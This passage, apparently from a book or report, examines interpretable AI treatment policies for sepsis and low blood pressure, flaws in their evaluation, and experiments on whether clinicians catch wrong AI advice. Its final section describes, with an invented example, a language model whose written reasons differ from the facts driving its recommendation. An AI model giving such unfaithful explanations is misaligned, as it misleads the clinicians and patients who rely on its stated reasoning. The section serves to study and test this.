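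Choi and colleagues used a simpler estimate, which is even closer to the invented example. They averaged the survival of patients who had received the dose their network recommended, and obtained up to 86.5%, against 76.5% for all patients. Doctors gave no vasopressor in 84% of the four-hour blocks. The network's recommendations matched about 67% of those decisions, but only about 21% on average at the other dose levels. By these figures, the doctor gave no vasopressor in roughly 19 of every 20 blocks where the vasopressor doses matched, so the matching patients were probably healthier to begin with.

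Komorowski and colleagues had also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's. This comparison has the same weakness. They also acknowledge in their reply that they averaged the difference in dose over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) describes an earlier neural-network policy. Among patients with the most severe organ failure, matching that policy's doses was not associated with the best outcomes, and the paper cautions against relying on the policy for these patients.

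### What the developers conceded

Jeter and colleagues also called the interpretability analysis "misleading at best". They imagined a policy that copies the doctors but withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. An importance ranking would put those illnesses near the top, but would not show that the policy stops treating patients who have them.

The developers replied that this example shows why their method is appropriate. They wanted to know which variables lead to a decision, "regardless of whether the decision is to give or not to give a drug". They also agreed that the ranking does not make the decisions for an individual patient interpretable. This is a much narrower claim than the one in the 2018 abstract, which describes the system's treatment decisions as "individualized and clinically interpretable".

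The developers had stronger replies to some other criticisms. Jeter and colleagues thought that the rankings for the doctors and the AI Clinician should be essentially identical, but the forests were predicting different decisions, so the rankings had no reason to match. Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments, and showed one patient for whom their version recommended nothing during hours of low blood pressure. The developers objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one selected case proves little. They added that the patient's doctors had tolerated a mean pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose.

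Looking at a patient's recommended doses over time at least raised a specific clinical question, which a ranking could not have done. It could also help investigators check for another problem that Jeter and colleagues describe. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same four-hour block, the record may show normal pressure and a vasopressor dose. The system might then learn to recommend vasopressors for patients whose pressure is normal. The developers conceded that four-hour blocks were quite coarse, and described them as a first compromise between the available data and how quickly patients' conditions change.

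Their reply describes the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients as a medical device. Some later work has tried to make such systems safer by constraining their advice. Carey and colleagues report that they tested a version of the 2017 policy that other researchers had modified to make fewer large jumps in vasopressor dose. A clinician can check such a limit directly against the recommended doses.

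### Later practice and tests in hospitals

Variable rankings are still the usual form of explanation in sepsis research. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict outcomes in sepsis rather than recommend treatment. Of these, 64 included some explanation, usually a ranking of variables for the whole model, produced after training. Few connected the explanation to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or what clinicians did with it. Only three of the 75 studies tested a model prospectively, on patients as they came in. Versions of the Boston database supplied data for 69 of the studies, so an error in it could affect most of the field.

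The AI Clinician has moved some way towards testing in hospitals. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, a study protocol, describes running the software in real time in four intensive-care units in two British hospital trusts, mainly to confirm that it works reliably. The Health Research Authority's summary of the plan, *AI Clinician XP1*, describes a first stage in "shadow mode", with recommendations hidden from the clinicians on duty, and a later stage that would display them to see whether clinicians found the tool acceptable. A registry entry, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists a further observational study with 64 planned participants. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but the entry, dated that February, gives its status as unknown. It is unclear whether either study has reported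 results.

Neither design could show that patients do better under the policy. In shadow mode, a patient receives the recommended dose only if the doctor would have chosen it anyway, so when the doctor's dose differs from the AI Clinician's, the outcome under the AI Clinician's dose remains unknown.

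## Reviewing treatment advice for low blood pressure region by region

The AI Clinician's policy is a table of 750 rows, too many for a group of doctors to sensibly review. Zhang and colleagues used records from the same Boston hospital, but designed their 2022 study of low blood pressure so that clinicians could check the whole policy before anyone used it. Their table has 19 rows, partly because it leaves out situations where doctors already agree.

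### From 102,844 hours to 19 regions

The study covers 15,653 intensive-care stays, three-quarters of them used for training. Zhang and colleagues split each stay into hours and kept the hours in which mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg, which gave them 102,844 time points for training. They sorted treatment into four options (nothing, fluids, vasopressors, or both) and ignored doses. They then built the policy in four steps:

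1. They measured how similar any two time points were, using the formula

   similarity = exp(−Σⱼ wⱼ² (xⱼ − xⱼ′)²),

   where xⱼ and xⱼ′ are the two values of variable j, and wⱼ is that variable's weight. Identical time points have a similarity of 1. The algorithm chose the weights that best predicted which treatment doctors gave.
2. For each time point, they looked at its neighbours, meaning those with a similarity of at least 0.95. A treatment counted as an option if at least 20 neighbours had received it. A time point with two or more options became a decision point.
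3. A clustering algorithm sorted the decision points into decision regions, which are groups of similar patients who received different treatments. It kept splitting a region if the patients on different treatments differed too much on average.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm chose the option in each region with the best long-run result, taking into account which regions patients tended to move to next.

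Nineteen regions had enough patients on each of at least two treatments. The policy gives advice only in these regions and follows usual practice everywhere else, so it can't recommend a treatment that doctors rarely tried on such patients.

The first and third steps still leave room for unfair comparisons. The weights reflect what doctors pay attention to, so a variable that affects survival but rarely influences treatment may count for little. The third step limited the average difference to one standard deviation. If the standard deviation of age were 15 years, the treated patients in a region could be almost 15 years older on average than the untreated ones.

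### The evaluation scores

Zhang and colleagues fitted three policies, each with a different goal, and scored them by off-policy evaluation on the patients held back from training.

| Policy | Score (higher is better) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Raise blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Lower the death rate at each stage | −0.48 | 785 |
| Survive 30 days | −0.30 | 705 |

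The effective sample sizes are a strength. Zhang and colleagues report that other attempts to learn treatments for low blood pressure from these data had effective sample sizes of a few hundred patients or fewer. Theirs are larger because the policies choose among common treatments and make fewer decisions per patient. Zhang and colleagues also capped the largest weights, which makes an estimate more stable but can bias it. They acknowledge that some regions may still have hidden confounding.

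The scores are hard to interpret because they combine blood pressure with survival. Each patient loses up to one point at every stage for low blood pressure, and one more point for dying. About 11% of the patients in the dataset died. If the same was true of those in the evaluation, deaths account for about 0.11 of the 0.67 points lost under current practice. Preventing every death would then improve the score by about 0.11, but the reported improvements range from 0.19 to 0.37. Most of the estimated benefit must therefore come from the blood pressure readings.

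The policy for raising blood pressure did worse on this score than the policy for survival, which is also a little strange because the first policy's goal was almost the same as the score. The gap of 0.14 is several times the reported margins of error, which suggests that the model of how patients move between regions doesn't fit the test patients very well.

As a further check, Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect on lactate, which usually falls when treatment is working. They estimated a reduction of 0.08 under two of the new policies and 0.06 under current practice, and they describe this performance as similar.

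### Going through the regions

Clinicians could see the average patient in each region, the recommendation under each goal, what doctors had done, and what tended to happen next. Much of the advice made sense to them. The policies recommended less treatment in regions with higher blood pressure, where doctors also gave less. Vasopressors, with or without fluids, were doctors' most common choice in 10 of the 19 regions, and the policies recommended them in seven or eight. Zhang and colleagues find this plausible because recent studies suggest that intensive-care patients may receive too much fluid.

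In region 2, blood pressure was only slightly low, and the patients' lactate, urine output and oxygen needs were not worrying, but doctors still tended to give vasopressors. The policy for raising blood pressure also recommended vasopressors, while the other two recommended no treatment. Comparing the three policies shows that the advice depends on whether the aim is to raise blood pressure or to improve the patient's outcome, and a clinician is well placed to say which of those matters.

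The advice for regions 6 and 7 was more worrying. The policies tended to recommend both fluids and vasopressors, although patients in region 6 had recently received large doses of both and already needed a lot of oxygen. Doctors may hold back fluids from such patients in case it enters their lungs. Patients in region 7 had already received high doses of vasopressors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier doses did little to stop the algorithm from recommending more, and that similar cases need further investigation.

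The way the study labelled treatments is worth investigating because it could make giving both vasopressors and fluids look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues counted consecutive hours in a region as one visit and combined all the treatments from that visit. A patient who received a vasopressor and died an hour later would count as "vasopressors only", whereas one who lived long enough to receive fluids as well would count as "both". A doctor who reads "give both" in region 6 may well object to it, but she can't tell from the recommendation that the labelling may have caused it.

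### No treatment for some of the sickest patients

Regions 17 and 18 contain the patients with the most severe low blood pressure, many of whom also have high lactate. Doctors disagreed about how to treat them, but the policy for raising blood pressure and the policy for reducing mortality both recommended doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor outcomes under every option. Doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, and the algorithm found little benefit from treating them.

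If outcomes are about equally bad whichever option is chosen, the records don't support withholding treatment any more than giving it. The policy recommends one option only because it has to return one. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning a set of treatments when their outcomes can't be distinguished. For region 17, that might mean listing all the options, which would at least show clinicians that the choice is open. Such a policy is harder to evaluate because the result depends on which treatment the clinician picks.

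How the study defined its goals may also have contributed to the recommendations of no treatment. Under the blood pressure goal, a patient who dies immediately loses one point, while a patient who recovers after passing through three more regions of low pressure loses 0.6 points in each, or about 1.8 in total. The algorithm would therefore rank the immediate death above the recovery. The goal of lowering the death rate at each stage has a similar flaw, since it deducts points for every stage the patient lives through but none for the death itself. The survival goal doesn't have this problem, and Zhang and colleagues do not list the survival policy among those that recommended no treatment in these regions.

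This may be a coincidence, which would be easy to check by increasing the penalty for death and refitting the policies. Inspection was useful for drawing attention to alarming advice, but the explanation clinicians found plausible, that these patients were beyond help, is not the only one. Choosing between the explanations requires looking at how the algorithm scored a death, which the table of regions doesn't show.

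### How clinicians changed the study

Zhang and colleagues used clinicians' comments to revise their policies, and they do not claim that the policies are correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier version in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*.

| | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 111 | 123 |
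| Low blood pressure | Systolic pressure below 90 mmHg | Mean pressure below 65 mmHg |
| Training time points | 555,196 | 102,844 |
| Groups of decision points | 33 | 19 |

The earlier version included the hours when a patient's blood pressure was normal, and one of its groups contained 117,730 decision points. In response to clinicians' feedback, the team concentrated on the hours when pressure was low. The team also added variables that clinicians said should count towards similarity, such as whether carbon dioxide was within a certain range, to the 20 that a random forest had picked. Clinicians could suggest these sensible changes because they could see which patients the algorithm had grouped together.

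It is less clear how much the changes improved the advice. Zhang and colleagues report that the best policy's advantage over current practice grew from 0.15 to 0.37, and take this as a sign that the changes helped. But the score for current practice also changed, from −1.11 in the 2021 paper to −0.67, although the doctors' decisions were the same. The two advantages come from different sets of hours and possibly different scoring, so they are not really comparable. Scoring both versions on the same hours would be a fairer test.

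To find out why doctors had departed from the recommendations, the team also read the progress notes of 50 patients from around the time of the disagreement. The notes contained general plans, such as weaning the patient off vasopressors "as tolerated", but no reasons for particular decisions, so other clinicians had to suggest explanations. For two example patients, they thought blood pressure had probably fallen because of the sedation needed to insert a breathing tube. The published list of variables includes neither sedation nor breathing tubes. Gennatas and colleagues had found that a missing breathing-tube variable distorted a model of deaths at the same hospital, so the omission is worth correcting.

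### Trees that describe what doctors do

Another way to get readable advice is to model doctors' decisions. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) fits decision trees that predict what a doctor will do next and that change as the patient's history grows. The method does not use outcomes to decide which action is best. For patients with possible Alzheimer's disease, the tree predicts whether the doctor will order a brain scan. It shows that doctors stop ordering scans once the diagnosis is clear, which matches published guidelines.

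Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand the decision process of several models. The POETREE tree scored 8.3 out of 10, and a simpler tree that ignored the patient's history scored 9.3. But the simpler tree was much worse at predicting scans. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, while POETREE's was 0.62, so even POETREE describes only some of what doctors do.

The tree that clinicians see is also simplified. Each split in the fitted model combines several variables, but the displayed tree keeps only the one with the largest weight. On the brain-scan data, this lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59. The loss is small, but a reader would need the full tree to know exactly what the model computes.

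Pace and colleagues suggest using such trees to flag unusual decisions. At 8.4% of visits, the model gave at least a 90% probability that the doctor would order a scan, and the doctor did not. Some of these decisions may be mistakes, and others may be good decisions based on information the model didn't have. Even a well-calibrated prediction of 90% will be wrong one time in ten.

### Recommending the usual treatment

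Matsson and colleagues turn a tree of this kind into a treatment policy. Each leaf contains patients whom doctors tend to treat alike, and the simplest policy recommends the most common treatment in the leaf. A looser version allows the two or three most common treatments, in the same proportions that doctors use. A third version picks whichever of the common treatments had the best average outcome.

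They tested these policies on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that inflames the joints, and 11,482 with sepsis. For arthritis, the outcome was a disease activity score, where 10 marks the boundary between low and moderate activity. The estimated average score was 11.1 under current practice and 9.3 under the policy of always giving the most common treatment. The estimate for that policy had an effective sample size of 406, compared with 3 to 7 for four reinforcement learning policies.

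This is encouraging, but the usual treatment for many arthritis patients is to stay on their current drug. Patients who stay on a drug may be those it suits, and the recorded scores may not fully capture how well it suits them.

The sepsis results show how a policy's value changes as it moves away from usual practice. The values use the AI Clinician's scale of −100 to +100, so they convert directly into mortality.

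| Policy for sepsis | Estimated value | Implied mortality | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 71.6 | 14% | 2,297 |
| Three most common dose combinations | 75.1 | 12% | 629 |
| Most common combination | 74.1 | 13% | 64 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 7% | 7 |
| A neural network trained by reinforcement learning | 89.3 | 5% | 1.7 |
| Random doses | 97.9 | 1% | 1.6 |

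An effective sample size of 1.6 is too small to support the finding that choosing doses of fluids and vasopressors at random is the best way to treat sepsis. The neural network's score is almost as unreliable, but it would be easier to believe because a mortality of 5% sounds more plausible.

The policies near the top of the table are much easier to evaluate, but their estimated benefits are much smaller. For the most common combination, the middle half of the estimates ran from 66.8 to 82.9, a range that includes the value for current practice.

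### What staying close to practice costs

A policy that recommends the most common treatment in each leaf repeats the majority's mistakes. Suppose a leaf contains 100 patients, and doctors give fluids to 70 of them. Unknown to the doctors, 20% of such patients die with fluids and 10% die without. Current practice leads to 14 + 3 = 17 deaths, while giving all 100 patients fluids would lead to 20. The policy removes the variation between doctors by recommending the more harmful option for everyone, and a clinician who shares the majority's view would find nothing wrong with it.

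Zhang and colleagues' method could do better here, because it can recommend the less common treatment as long as enough patients received it. If the comparison between treatments were fair, it would choose no fluids, and ten of the 100 patients would die. But it depends more on that comparison being fair, and it can't recommend a third treatment that no doctor ever gave, even if that treatment would have saved all 100 patients.

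*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach further. The software recommends a treatment only if enough similar patients received it and their average outcome was at least as good as that of similar patients overall. Otherwise it leaves the decision to the doctor. Sharma, Benac and colleagues argue that staying close to current practice is too cautious where doctors vary and often choose badly, since the better option is already in the records. In tests on data from patients with low blood pressure, the software required at least 50 similar cases and left more than 95% of decisions to the doctor. It was the only method tested whose estimated value was higher than that of current practice. Clinicians can review so few recommendations quickly, but any improvement has to come from less than 5% of decisions.

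All these methods work only if differences in treatment produce differences in outcome that are visible in the records. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tested this in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, using records from 33,779 patients with sepsis. They trained models to predict how a patient's condition would change over the next 6 to 18 hours, with and without the doses of fluids and vasopressors as inputs. Accuracy barely changed when they included the doses or when they replaced the real doses with those of other patients.

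Doctors did vary in the doses they gave, since a separate model could not predict them well. Park and colleagues suggest that the variation may be too small to have a measurable effect, perhaps because doctors mostly choose from a range of doses that work about equally well. They also say that their models may have failed to use the information, and that looking only at the most important decision points might show a clearer effect. Decision regions are one attempt to do that, but they are defined by disagreement among doctors, which doesn't guarantee that the choice makes much difference to the patient.

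## How clinicians respond to wrong advice that comes with an explanation

The clinicians who reviewed Zhang and colleagues' 19 regions could see the whole policy and weren't treating a patient at the time. When a hospital uses such software, a clinician usually sees one recommendation for one patient, sometimes with an explanation. FDA's independent-review criterion is most useful if the clinician notices when that recommendation is wrong. Several research groups have tested whether clinicians notice by deliberately giving them wrong advice, though the explanations were mostly highlighted images or lists of important variables rather than decision trees.

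### Persuading clinicians and helping them spot errors

An explanation can change clinicians' decisions without helping them notice wrong advice. Suppose clinicians who see no explanation follow 70% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. The table compares three hypothetical explanations, assuming the software is correct nine times in ten. A decision counts as right if the clinician follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice.

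| Explanation | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 68% |
| Makes all advice more convincing | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| Makes clinicians warier of all advice | 55% | 35% | 56% |
| Helps them tell good advice from bad | 85% | 35% | 83% |

The convincing explanation raises overall accuracy by 12 points because most of the advice is correct, but it leaves patients who get wrong advice worse off than before. Researchers who reported only overall accuracy would struggle to distinguish it from the explanation that helps clinicians spot errors. If they tested only correct advice, they could not distinguish the two at all, since clinicians follow 85% of correct advice with either one. To find out whether an explanation helps clinicians detect errors, researchers have to include wrong advice and report the results for it separately.

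### Biased models and highlighted X-rays

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states respond to wrong AI predictions. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

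The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see explanations as well, in the form of heatmaps that colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or older. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

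Without AI, the participants' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps might therefore have done slight harm, or they might have prevented nearly two-thirds of the damage. Clinicians who saw the biased model's heatmaps clearly still did much worse than they had with no AI. If the heatmaps had worked mainly by exposing errors, they would probably also have helped far more with the biased model than with the ordinary one, but the estimated benefits were 2.3 points with the biased model and 1.5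 with the ordinary one.

The fault was visible in the heatmaps, but a clinician had to notice that the colour lay over bone, guess that the model was responding to age, and then disregard its prediction. Jabbour similarly says in the university's article that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not how. More clinicians might well have caught the fault if they had read it as a split in a tree, such as "80 or older: pneumonia likely", but the experiment did not test this.

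### Explained doses for sepsis

Researchers can usually establish a correct diagnosis and mark clinicians against it, but this is much harder to do for treatment. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied how far the AI Clinician's advice changed the doses doctors chose. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients each. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a list of the variables that had most influenced it.

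| Advice | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with important variables | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are relative to what doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice. The AI recommendation clearly influenced their prescriptions, and adding the list of variables made no real difference to that influence.

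The sepsis experiment measured influence on clinicians, but it could not measure whether they detected errors, because nobody knew which doses were best for these patients. The average could even hide better judgement. If half of the advice in the invented table above were wrong, clinicians would follow 60% of it overall, both with no explanation and with the explanation that helps them tell good advice from bad. Their decisions would improve with that explanation even though their overall acceptance stayed the same. Nothing suggests that this happened with the sepsis doses, but the experiment could not have detected it.

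On average, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. Some said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. When asked what evidence would matter to them in using such a system, the doctors rated randomised trials above observational studies (3.33 against 3.01 out of 5).

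Nagendran and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that bear more directly on automation bias. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another, on choosing psychiatric drugs, explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations. In a third, outside medicine, people moved further towards a recommendation if it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. The mere presence of an explanation may have reassured them.

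### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

Doctors did much better in a later experiment by the same group. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis. They chose doses before seeing a recommendation, which the researchers had made up, and four kinds of explanation. In two of the six cases the recommendation was unsafe, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose.

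The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop a recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases in which the doctor only asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

These figures do not show that the explanations helped, because every doctor saw an explanation. The best available clue is in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), which reports where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times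 in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but the sample was too small to show whether that difference was real. They did not look back at the chart or the monitor any more often after unsafe advice.

They most likely succeeded because each doctor had already chosen a dose and could see that the recommendation was far from it. If so, asking clinicians to decide on a treatment before they see the advice may protect patients more than explaining the advice does, though the researchers did not test this. The errors were also easier to catch because the doctors were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their use of extreme doses may overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. A dose that is wrong by a third would be much harder to notice.

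The doctors' caution also led them to stop safe recommendations. If one recommendation in 20 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Roughly seven in eight of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping safe recommendations may do little harm if the doctor's own dose is just as good, but it would cancel much of the benefit of software that chose better doses than doctors.

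Rejecting a recommendation doesn't always mean escaping its influence. The researchers measured influence as

(final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose),

so that 0 means the doctor ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. Suppose a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50, says she would stop it, and settles on 0.14. Her influence score is only 0.1, but she has raised the dose by 40%. In the simulation, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. With so few doctors this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to record the final dose as well as whether the doctor objected.

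### Experiments that favour explanations

Some studies report that explained advice improves decisions. One of them, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, used only cases in which the advice was correct, as the researchers acknowledge. Its results therefore can't show whether the explanations would help clinicians reject a wrong diagnosis or make them more likely to accept it.

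Other studies find that the advice helps and the explanation adds little. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias. One of these compared three kinds of explanation and found that people understood and trusted counterfactual explanations most, but its 118 participants were not experts.

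The most favourable recent result concerns a treatment. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) built explanations for a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. With help from the system and its explanations, junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately and felt more confident. Senior clinicians also felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. The juniors' improvement is encouraging, but it could have come from following good advice more readily, catching bad advice, or both.

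The way He and colleagues produced the explanations makes this distinction especially important. Their method estimates how much each variable, and each pair of variables, adds to or subtracts from the recommended dose. It looks for the estimates that minimise

mismatch with the network's doses + λ × conflict with medical knowledge.

The first term rewards faithfulness, the second rewards plausibility, and λ sets the balance between them. Three experts reviewed the explanations, and the team kept adding constraints based on their feedback and on clinical guidelines until the experts agreed that the explanations made medical sense. These constraints affect only the explanations, not the doses that the network recommends.

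Suppose a faulty network recommends two units less insulin when a patient's morning glucose is high. A faithful explanation would show "high morning glucose: −2 units", and most doctors would object. If the explanation method is constrained so that high glucose can't lower the dose, it has to report zero or more for glucose and attribute the reduction to something else, such as the patient's age. The doctor then sees a reasonable explanation for a faulty dose. Constraints are useful for removing strange explanations that come from the explanation method when the network is fine, but a reader can't tell whether a constraint has removed one of those or hidden a fault in the network.

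### Ratings of readable rules

Researchers who build readable models often ask people how interpretable the models are. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study of a model that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The model has 207 rules, with an average of 3.5 conditions each, and several rules can apply to the same patient. The 29 participants, a mix of AI specialists and others such as health professionals, saw each of four patients' results in three formats and rated each format from 1 to 5.

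| Format | Interpretability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The rules that applied to the patient | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Chart of grouped factors | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| List of grouped factors with percentages | 3.85 | 3.82 |

The grouped factors combine the model's 79 variables into 29 familiar headings such as age, smoking and surgery, which helps explain why people preferred them to a page of numerical conditions. A model with readable rules may still be hard to follow when many of them apply at once, and AI specialists did not rate the raw rules significantly differently from anyone else.

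But the preferred formats leave out the cut-offs and how conditions combine. Those details revealed the filled-in oxygen readings in the 126 intensive-care rules.

Umbrico and colleagues also measured faithfulness, and found that it did not match the ratings. They replaced the variables that an explanation ranked highest with values from other patients, and recorded how far the model's support for its original prediction fell on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger fall means that the ranking had picked out variables the model depended on. Over the first ten replacements, the average fall was 0.30 when they ranked variables by how often each appeared in the patient's rules, 0.26 when they used the weighting behind the more popular formats, and 0.04 when they replaced variables in random order. The popular formats therefore used a ranking that was much better than chance but somewhat less faithful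 than a plain count.

Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, collected similar ratings for treatment policies. Their method writes a policy as a list of boxes, each giving ranges for several variables, and recommends a treatment to patients whose values fall inside any box. They asked ten practitioners, mostly doctors, to rate a policy for choosing between one and two HIV drugs from 0 ("black box") to 10 ("fully transparent"). Nine rated it above 5, and nine said they would consider using such recommendations. The practitioners slightly preferred a decision tree.

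The questionnaire printed the whole policy, so readers can work out what it recommends. One possible patient is a 50-year-old with no history of drug abuse, a CD4 count of 500 and a CD8 count of 1,000 (both measure immune cells), and a score of 90 out of 100 for coping with daily life. The policy recommends two drugs if this patient weighs between 81.8 and 89.81 kg, and one drug otherwise. At 89 kg the patient would get two drugs, but would get only one after gaining 1 kg or losing 8 kg.

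It is hard to think of a medical reason for this narrow range. The algorithm sets the edges of each box at the lowest and highest values in some group of trial patients, so 89.81 kg is probably one patient's weight. The data came from a randomised trial, so confounding by indication does not explain the range, which may be due to chance.

A practitioner could notice all this and still give the policy 9 out of 10, because it is transparent. Nobody asked the practitioners whether the recommendations were right. Their willingness to use the policy is also hard to interpret, because the questionnaire described it as the researchers' new system, designed to be interpretable and accurate, and said the alternatives had no guarantee of accuracy.

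Neither set of ratings measures whether participants detect errors. To measure that, researchers need to include recommendations they know are wrong and count how many the participants reject. A clearer display might help people find faults or might make a faulty rule more convincing, and it could get a high clarity rating in either case.

### Looking for a planted fault in a tree

No published study appears to have given clinicians a treatment tree with a deliberate fault and counted how many of them found it. Jabbour and colleagues planted faults but showed them through heatmaps rather than a tree. The clinicians who read the intensive-care rules rated patients' risk of death, not a treatment.

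Such an experiment would not need to be large. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to see a recommendation alone or with the tree that produced it. If half of the clinicians rejected the wrong advice when they saw it alone, then by the standard formula, about 93 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% among those who also saw the tree. Jabbour and colleagues recruited more than twice that many in total. The experiment would also have to include sound trees, because otherwise a clinician who objected to every tree would appear to be good at finding faults.

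The result would depend heavily on which fault the researchers chose. They could swap the treatments in two leaves, so that the tree gives the drug to Carla and the operation to Dev, or add a split on something nobody knows in time, like the transfusion question in the splenic tree. Clinicians would probably catch many such faults. The researchers could also use a tree whose splits all look sensible but whose advice comes from an unfair comparison, such as one between patients who responded to fluids and patients who did not. The printed tree contains no sign of that fault, so showing it to clinicians could hardly help them and might make them more confident in the advice. A good result on swapped leaves would therefore not show that clinicians can catch the confounding that makes learned treatment rules hard to trust.

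### Written reasons from language models

A large language model can recommend a treatment and explain why, but the reasons it gives may not be the facts that determined the recommendation. It writes the explanation as it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Because its training text contains justifications for a great many medical decisions, it can usually generate a plausible one for whatever it recommends, and the result may read like a colleague's account of a decision.

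Investigators can test whether the reasons are faithful by changing one fact in the patient's record and asking for a new recommendation. Answers can vary between runs, so investigators need to run each version several times. Suppose Dev, who is 84, arrives on a Saturday, and a language model recommends the drug, writing, "At his age, an operation would be too dangerous." The table gives invented results for 20 runs of each version.

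| Change to Dev's record | Runs that recommend the drug |
|---|---|
| None | 19 of 20 |
| Age changed from 84 to 60 | 18 of 20 |
| Arrival changed from Saturday to Tuesday | 5 of 20 |

The model's recommendation depends heavily on the day of the week, which the paragraph doesn't mention, and Dev's age, the stated reason, makes almost no difference. A surgeon who read only the paragraph would probably agree with it, even though the model is using much the same bad rule as the weekend tree at the start, which she would have rejected at once.

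The test can miss a genuine reason, because changing that reason may have no effect if another is enough by itself. If Dev also has severe heart failure, the model might still recommend the drug for him at 60, and investigators would have to change both facts together to find out. Umbrico and colleagues point out the same problem in their rule-based model, where several overlapping rules may support one prediction. They also warn that swapping values between patients can create clinically implausible combinations. In a written record, other details may reveal the original fact. Changing Dev's age to 60 achieves little if the notes still include his retirement 20 years ago. The test also can't reveal the influence of facts that nobody thinks to change.

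Investigators could use the same method to check language models that review other models' rules, such as the one that labels each proposed scoring rule plausible or implausible and gives a brief reason. They could reverse a rule's direction and see whether the label changes. If the model gives an equally good reason for the opposite rule, its reasons are very weak evidence that a rule is plausible.

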